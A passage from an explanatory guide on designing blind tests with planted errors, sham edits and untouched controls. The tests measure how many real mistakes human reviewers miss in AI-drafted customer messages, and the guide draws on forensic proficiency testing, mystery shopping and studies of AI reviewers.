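Evidence from the organisation's own work is more useful than a ratio borrowed from an airport or a hospital. The simplest such evidence is errors found later, because they set a firm upper limit on the detection rate. If customers report 6 errors that the message reviewers had approved, the batch contained at least 24 real errors, and the team caught at most 75% of them (18 of 24). This rules out any r above 0.83 for that batch and shows that the seeding formula's estimate of 2 missed errors was too low. A re-check by an expert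 or a second reviewer can lower the limit further by finding errors that no customer noticed.

The lower end of the range is harder to justify, since no search can rule out errors that nobody recognises. The manager has to choose the largest number of missed errors that seems plausible, using the upper limit from a re-check and an allowance for what the expert overlooked. If that number is 22, the real detection rate is 45% and r is 0.5. The team's result would then be "90% on planted errors, and probably between 45% and 75% on real ones". If the manager applies the same range of r to a later test, the sampling error in that test's result adds further uncertainty. If the later test also gives 45 of 50, multiplying the lower end of its sampling range by the lower end of r, and the upper end by the upper end, widens the estimate to between 39% and 80%.

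Such a wide range may still be enough for a decision. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an organisation that re-inspects any document in which it has found less than 57% of the defects. If inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, but the organisation thinks there are only 24, it will calculate a detection rate of 83% instead of 67%. It will still be right not to re-inspect the document, because both figures are above 57%.

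The message team's manager can work backwards in the same way. If the organisation requires its reviewers to catch 70% of real errors, a test score of 90% meets that requirement only if r is at least 0.78. Because r is between 0.5 and 0.83, the manager can't tell whether the team meets it. Re-checking more of the drafts that the team approved might help, but planting another 500 errors of the same kind would not.

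## How to design an injected-item test for AI output review

The message team needs planted errors that resemble the AI system's own to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. It also needs controls to detect when the planted errors differ from the real ones. Most of the methods for building such a test come from forensic laboratories, mystery shopping and benchmarks for AI reviewers. Nobody appears to have combined these methods to test people who review AI outputs.

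Suppose the team reviews 1,000 drafts in a typical month. The reviewers catch 18 real errors and customers report another 6, so at least 2.4% of the drafts contain an error.

### The claim the test must support

The manager should start by writing down what the result is for, because a test that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

| Purpose | What the test needs | What it can do without |
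|---|---|---|
| Training reviewers | Frequent errors and immediate feedback | An accurate detection rate |
| Comparing reviewers | The same mix of errors for everyone, and many tests per person | Errors exactly as hard as real ones |
| Estimating real misses | Realistic errors at close to the natural rate, and separate evidence on real errors | Scores for individuals |

Mejia and colleagues want more forensic laboratories to adopt blind proficiency tests, but they state that these tests are not studies of error rates and should not replace such studies.

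A bad result is often easier to interpret than a good one. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flawed reasoning in papers to test AI systems that write peer reviews. They argue that a system that fails under controlled conditions will also fail on real papers, but that success would not guarantee good performance in practice. Similarly, if the message reviewers catch only 40% of planted errors that are at least as easy to catch as real ones, the manager can act without first estimating how much the test inflates the detection rate.

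Estimating real misses is the most demanding purpose, so the rest of the protocol is for that.

### Where the planted errors come from

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting statements that AI models make up, distinguishes natural from synthetic errors. Natural errors reflect how a model fails at its intended task, while synthetic errors reflect the procedure that created them. Errors that a model makes under conditions chosen to provoke them fall between the two. For the message queue, this gives the following order, from most to least like real faults.

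| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past misses, replayed | A wrong refund that a customer reported in March | Includes only misses that someone later found |
| Errors the model makes unprompted | A wrong deadline that an expert finds in a new draft | Rare and expensive to find |
| Errors the evaluator provokes | A policy the model invents when it can't see the real one | The provocation affects which errors occur |
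| Edited outputs | A correct refund of £60 that the evaluator changes to £90 | The edit can leave traces |
| Wholly synthetic items | An invented customer, order and reply | The whole item may look unlike ordinary work |

Past misses are real errors that got past reviewers, but they are a biased sample. A customer whose refund is £30 short will probably complain, while one who gets £30 too much probably won't. A test made only of past misses would also be too hard, because it would leave out the errors that reviewers easily catch. The evaluator can replay caught and missed errors in their known ratio, here three to one, though this still leaves out errors that nobody noticed. In a small team, a reviewer may also remember the original draft.

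*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for detecting AI errors, gives several reasons for not relying on errors that models make unprompted: they are infrequent and unpredictable, they differ between models, and they are expensive to label. If 2.4% of drafts contain an error, an expert would have to read about 2,100 drafts to find 50 faulty ones, even if they missed none. The advantage of using unprompted errors is that nobody has to edit a draft to insert one. The expert can read new drafts before the reviewers do, leave the faulty ones in the queue as test items, and stop them from going out.

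Provoking errors is quicker. *Beyond the Chat* (2023), a study of AI-assisted text editing, used a second prompt that told the model to introduce subtle factual errors and included examples from an earlier study. The system alternated between this prompt and the standard one, so accurate and inaccurate suggestions came from the same model in the same chat. Someone evaluating the message team could instead hide the returns policy from the AI system. But a model that can't see the policy will probably invent one more often than it misreads one, so the mix of errors may be wrong.

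Edited outputs need screening because some edits don't create a real error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used a language model to plant errors in scientific papers and explain why each was wrong. A second check removed edits that looked like typos, such as a wrong value that the paper never used again, and edits that were not errors, such as a new value still within the permitted range. In Dycke and Gurevych's study, human judges found that about 90% of the planted flaws made the paper less sound. If 5 of the message team's 50 planted errors were harmless, reviewers who caught 90% of the other 45 and correctly approved the harmless ones would score only 81%. A second person should therefore check every planted error against the customer's record.

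Wholly synthetic items are the weakest basis for an estimate, but they can cover serious errors the team has never seen, such as a draft that reveals another customer's address.

If the evaluator can use test items from two sources, comparing their detection rates gives an early warning of inflation. If reviewers catch 95% of edited errors but 60% of unprompted ones, then probably either they are responding to something in the edits or the edited errors are too easy.

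For the message team, suppose the evaluator chooses edited outputs and models them on the errors that reviewers caught or customers reported.

### The same path for every draft

Test drafts should come from the current version of the AI system and pass through the same template, formatting and queue as ordinary drafts. The evaluator should make the edit before the software formats the draft, so that a changed amount appears in bold if other amounts do. Each draft also needs a plausible customer record and an ordinary arrival time.

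Mejia and colleagues report that realistic paperwork was as important as realistic evidence. If police forms usually contain messy handwriting and spelling mistakes, the test forms should too. Examiners also know which drugs are common in which neighbourhoods and which officers only make large seizures, so a test case has to fit those patterns. Message reviewers may similarly notice a customer who writes unusually well or orders something the shop rarely sells.

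The evaluator needs to track the test drafts without revealing them. Mejia and colleagues recommend a flag in the laboratory's software that only quality staff can see. For firearms tests, Neuman and colleagues describe how staff mark bullets with ultraviolet ink that examiners can't see during their work. For messages, the evaluator could keep a list of the test drafts' numbers outside the review software. The numbers should not be consecutive, since consecutive case numbers gave away some of Houston's tests.

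Supervisors in Houston's drugs section also give similar tests to people who don't sit together. The message team's evaluator won't need to do this if they use each error only once per period.

Someone outside the review team should run the test, and as few people as possible should know which drafts belong to it. Mejia and colleagues warn that friendships between laboratory staff and police officers could lead to tip-offs. For the same reason, a team leader who talks with reviewers all day would be a poor choice to run the test.

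### Sham edits and untouched controls

A sham edit is a harmless change that the evaluator makes in the same way as a planted error. Suppose two copied conversations each concern the return of two £30 lamps, and the evaluator changes the refund in both drafts from £60 to £90. In one conversation, the evaluator also changes the order record to three lamps, so £90 is correct in that draft and wrong in the other. The sham edit for an invented policy is a true policy added in the same place, and for a deleted fee it is a deleted pleasantry.

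Untouched controls are unedited drafts that an expert has confirmed to be sound. The evaluator should choose the test drafts first and then randomly assign each one an error, a sham edit or no change. Otherwise, the planted errors might end up mostly in short, simple messages.

Dycke and Gurevych's study is the closest precedent. They made 391 faulty versions of 133 research papers and 540 harmless versions. The faults included reducing a result in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 and claiming that a system outperformed all existing models when the authors had compared it with only some of them. The harmless edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes or altered the layout. Both kinds of edit changed roughly similar amounts of text.

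The AI reviewers' output changed a lot even after harmless edits. Depending on the system, only 27% to 57% of the points raised in either review appeared in both. An evaluator who compared only the original and faulty papers could have mistaken these differences for a response to the flaws. No system reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless edits, as measured by the number of comments about soundness, the tone of the review or the overall score. The models are old by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI reviewers, but it shows why a test needs harmless edits as a baseline.

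Suppose the message team gets one of the following results.

| Type of draft | Flagged, first result | Flagged, second result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 90% | 90% |
| Sham edit | 4% | 40% |
| Untouched control | 3% | 3% |

In the first result, reviewers treat drafts with sham edits almost like untouched ones, so they are probably responding to the injected errors. In the second, the editing alone makes them flag 40% of drafts, so it must also account for some of the 90% they flag when the edits contain errors.

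Subtracting 40% from 90% would usually be too harsh, because a reviewer may notice both the edit and the error. If editing would trigger a flag on 40% of the faulty drafts as well, the share in which reviewers noticed the error itself is between 50% and 90%. If noticing the edit and noticing the error are independent, it is

(90% − 40%) / (100% − 40%) = 83%

The evaluator can narrow this range by asking reviewers to state what is wrong each time they flag a draft. A comment such as "The refund should be £60" shows that the reviewer found the error, while "this reads oddly" does not.

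Untouched controls matter most when reviewers flag many sound items. In the database study by Venkat and Anjali, the automated checks withheld a third to two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone planted an error in them. Withholding those answers again afterward did not show that the checks had detected anything. The checks withheld between 70% and 91% of the answers they had previously let through when the planted error was of a kind that another language model had to judge.

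Someone also has to check that the sham edits are harmless. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, began with 28 rewrites of whole papers meant to preserve the meaning. None passed the checks. Some had changed how cautious a claim was, and others had confused planned work with completed work. The researchers then switched to editing single paragraphs. One of them inspected 20 edits that had passed the automated checks and found them all valid, but with so few, up to 14% of such edits could still have been invalid. In a customer message, changing "we aim to refund you by Friday" to "we will refund you by Friday" creates a new promise, and a reviewer would be right to flag it.

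Before the test starts, the evaluator should also check that the scoring works. Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score, and confirmed that their method detected the difference. For the message team, a colleague who has the list of planted errors could flag all of them in a trial run. If the software reports a detection rate below 100%, the evaluator needs to fix the scoring.

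### Whether judges can tell planted errors from real ones

Sham edits show whether reviewers react to editing, but the planted errors might also differ from real ones in kind or style. To test this, the evaluator can show judges pairs of drafts, one with a planted error and one with a real error, and ask them to pick the planted one. The judges should know the work but not be on the team being tested.

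Suppose the evaluator injects errors into 150 drafts by the same method, gives 50 chosen at random to the reviewers, and gives the other 100 to the judges. The evaluator pairs each of those 100 with a draft containing a real error of the same type and severity. Without this matching, a judge could pick out an injected error just by knowing that the AI system rarely gets refunds wrong.

Judges who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is

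1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

If the judges choose correctly in 53 pairs, their true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. To see what 63% would mean, suppose they recognise a share d of the planted errors and guess on the rest. Their success rate is then

d + (1 − d) / 2 = (1 + d) / 2

A result near 50% doesn't prove that planted and real errors look the same. The result of 53 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 63%, which would mean that judges recognise about a quarter of the planted errors (d = 26%). If reviewers caught every error they recognised as planted and 60% of the others, this would add about 10 percentage points to their score. The evaluator would need about 400 pairs to reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

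The pairs should also differ from each other. If ten judges each look at the same ten pairs, they make 100 decisions but can reveal flaws in only ten planted errors.

Judges may spot test drafts more easily than reviewers because they know that one draft in each pair is a test and can compare the two. But reviewers see test drafts for months and may learn signs that a judge would miss in an afternoon. The evaluator should ask judges to explain their choices, fix whatever gave the test drafts away and repeat the test with new pairs.

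A team with few known real errors can instead ask judges to tell drafts with sham edits from untouched drafts. This would show whether editing leaves noticeable traces, but not whether the injected errors are realistic.

### Frequency, timing and feedback

The evaluator should plant errors slowly, because people flag more readily when faults are common. Planting all 50 in one month, along with 50 sham edits, would raise the share of faulty drafts from 2.4% to nearly 7%. Planting five a month with five sham edits would raise it only to 2.9%, but the test would take ten months. If the AI system is updated during that time, the evaluator should report the results from before and after the update separately.

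Houston's target of 5% of casework would be too high for the message team because it would mean planting 50 errors a month, twice the number of known real ones. Blood samples with alcohol are presumably common in drink-driving cases, so adding more changes the analysts' work less than adding errors to a queue where errors are rare.

The evaluator should insert planted errors at random times and avoid giving a reviewer two close together. The review software should assign test drafts the same way it assigns real ones.

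Training and measurement need opposite settings. Reviewers learn more from frequent errors and immediate feedback, but both make them more likely to flag drafts. An organisation that wants to do both, as airports do with threat image projection, can keep two sets of planted errors. Reviewers get immediate feedback on the training errors but none on the measurement errors until the test ends, so even after deciding on a draft with a measurement error, they can't tell it from an ordinary one.

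A permanent training programme should continue during the measurement. If the programme is temporary, the evaluator should wait until its effect has worn off.

Withholding feedback could let a reviewer who misunderstands the returns policy keep making the same mistake for ten months. The manager should decide in advance which misses are serious enough to tell the reviewer about at once, and should record each time this happens.

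### Keeping planted errors away from customers

When a reviewer approves a test draft, the software should move it to a folder that only the evaluator can open. The safest arrangement is for the sending system to check every approved draft against the evaluator's list and to send nothing if it can't read the list. The evaluator should first try this with harmless drafts addressed to a test account.

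Approving a refund might also trigger a payment, and flagging a draft might prompt a colleague to phone the customer. Mejia and colleagues describe similar risks in forensic laboratories, where a report on a mock case must not reach prosecutors and a volunteer's DNA profile must not enter a national database. They recommend involving other departments where necessary but telling as few people as possible about each test. In the message queue, the evaluator should also keep test drafts out of customer records and any data used to improve the AI system.

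Using copies of old conversations avoids delaying replies to real customers, though the evaluator has to update the names, dates and orders. If the evaluator edits a live draft instead, the customer still needs a correct reply on time.

### Used items and suspicions

The evaluator should retire an error once anyone has reviewed it, because people remember unusual drafts and talk about them. A used draft can still serve as a training example.

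The evaluator also needs to know which drafts reviewers suspected of being planted. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, actors posing as patients consulted doctors online, and the researchers counted the detection rate as zero because no doctor voiced suspicion. But doctors may have had suspicions they didn't mention. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, researchers asked pharmacists to phone them whenever they suspected a customer was an actor. The pharmacists had to give the date, the time and the drug dispensed, so the researchers could identify and exclude the visit.

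Message reviewers probably won't remember individual drafts at the end of a ten-month test, so the evaluator could ask them each week which drafts they suspected were tests, or add a "possible test" button to the software. Either method would also show how often reviewers suspect ordinary drafts. If they suspect a fifth of the planted errors and a fifth of the real errors they catch, they are probably reacting to errors in general rather than recognising tests.

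Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%, but suspect that 10 of the drafts in which they caught errors were tests. Excluding those drafts leaves 35 catches out of 40, or 88%. The second figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a reviewer may suspect a test because the error is obvious, and excluding such drafts removes easy catches. The evaluator should report both figures.

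### Disclosure, workload and discipline

An organisation can tell reviewers that tests take place, roughly how often, who sees the results and what the consequences could be, and still keep the tests blind by not saying which drafts are tests. ESOMAR, an international market research association, requires mystery shopping in a client's own organisation to be transparent.

Researchers sometimes also withhold part of a test's purpose. *Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* (Meng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes sending actors to clinics to find out whether staff treated patients worse because of HIV or their sexual orientation. The staff had agreed to take part in a study of communication with "marginalized patients", but the researchers did not mention either when recruiting them. Similarly, a manager could tell reviewers that the tests cover accuracy without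 revealing that many involve missing fees.

*Simulation-based education*, a discussion of deception in medical training, warns that clinicians may feel betrayed by an unannounced test even if they agreed to it months earlier. Telling reviewers before each test would make them more alert, so a regular reminder that tests occur, perhaps once a year, seems a better compromise.

Meng and colleagues analyse their results by group, but they warn that a data breach could link bad behaviour to individual staff and threaten their jobs. They recommend explaining this risk when asking for consent. To limit this risk, the message team's evaluator should store names separately from results and delete the names once they are no longer needed for the analysis.

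The UK Market Research Society's *Mystery Shopping Research Guidelines* (2013) advise that organisations should ideally use results for training and rewards rather than discipline. Small samples are another reason to avoid discipline. If ten reviewers share 50 planted errors over ten months, each sees about five, and a manager who disciplined someone for missing three would be acting largely on chance. One European airport needed an average of 214 tests per screener for a score reliable enough to have consequences.

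Deliberate misconduct is harder to exclude. Mejia and colleagues argue that blind tests are one of the few ways to detect it, because people who know about a test can follow the rules for that case. A planted error might reveal that a reviewer approves drafts without opening them. The organisation should say beforehand how it would handle this and check the software's records for confirmation before accusing anyone.

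Ten extra drafts a month add about 1% to the team's reading. These drafts should count towards any quota, or reviewers will have to rush. The evaluator's work takes longer than the extra reading. According to Hundl and colleagues, a blind programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Materials were cheap in most of Houston's sections, but blood tubes for toxicology cost almost $29,000 in 2018. A message team wouldn't need such supplies, but it would have to pay for the judges' and the expert's time.

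Cost and fear help explain why blind testing is rare. Mejia and colleagues report that only 10% of US forensic laboratories used it in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002. Forensic examiners have traditionally claimed to make no errors, and laboratories may have to disclose test results in court, so a director may see more risk than benefit in looking for mistakes. Laboratory managers who met to discuss these obstacles agreed that a programme needs a senior supporter. They also suggested that laboratories share materials and treat a failed test as a chance to learn, as airlines treat a crash in a flight simulator. The message team should therefore have a senior manager agree before the test to accept a poor result.

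### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge how far off the detection rate could be. An evaluator who didn't measure something should say so, as Litvak does about false positives. Venkat and Anjali recommend reporting detection results for real errors next to those for planted ones. The message team's report could look like this.

| What to report | Message team's result |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how many real errors the team misses |
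| Item source | 50 edited drafts, modelled on errors that reviewers caught or customers reported |
| Prevalence | At least 2.4% of ordinary drafts had an error; 2.9% of all drafts during the test |
| Blinding | Reviewers knew about the programme but not which drafts were tests; they suspected 10 of the 50 |
| Detection rate and 95% interval | 45 of 50 (90%), interval 79% to 96%; 35 of 40 (88%) without suspected drafts |
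| False alarms | 6 of 200 untouched controls (3%) and 2 of 50 sham edits (4%) |
| Distinguishability | Judges identified the planted error in 53 of 100 pairs, interval 43% to 63% |
| Evidence on real faults | Reviewers caught 180 real errors and customers reported 60 others, so the team caught at most 75% |
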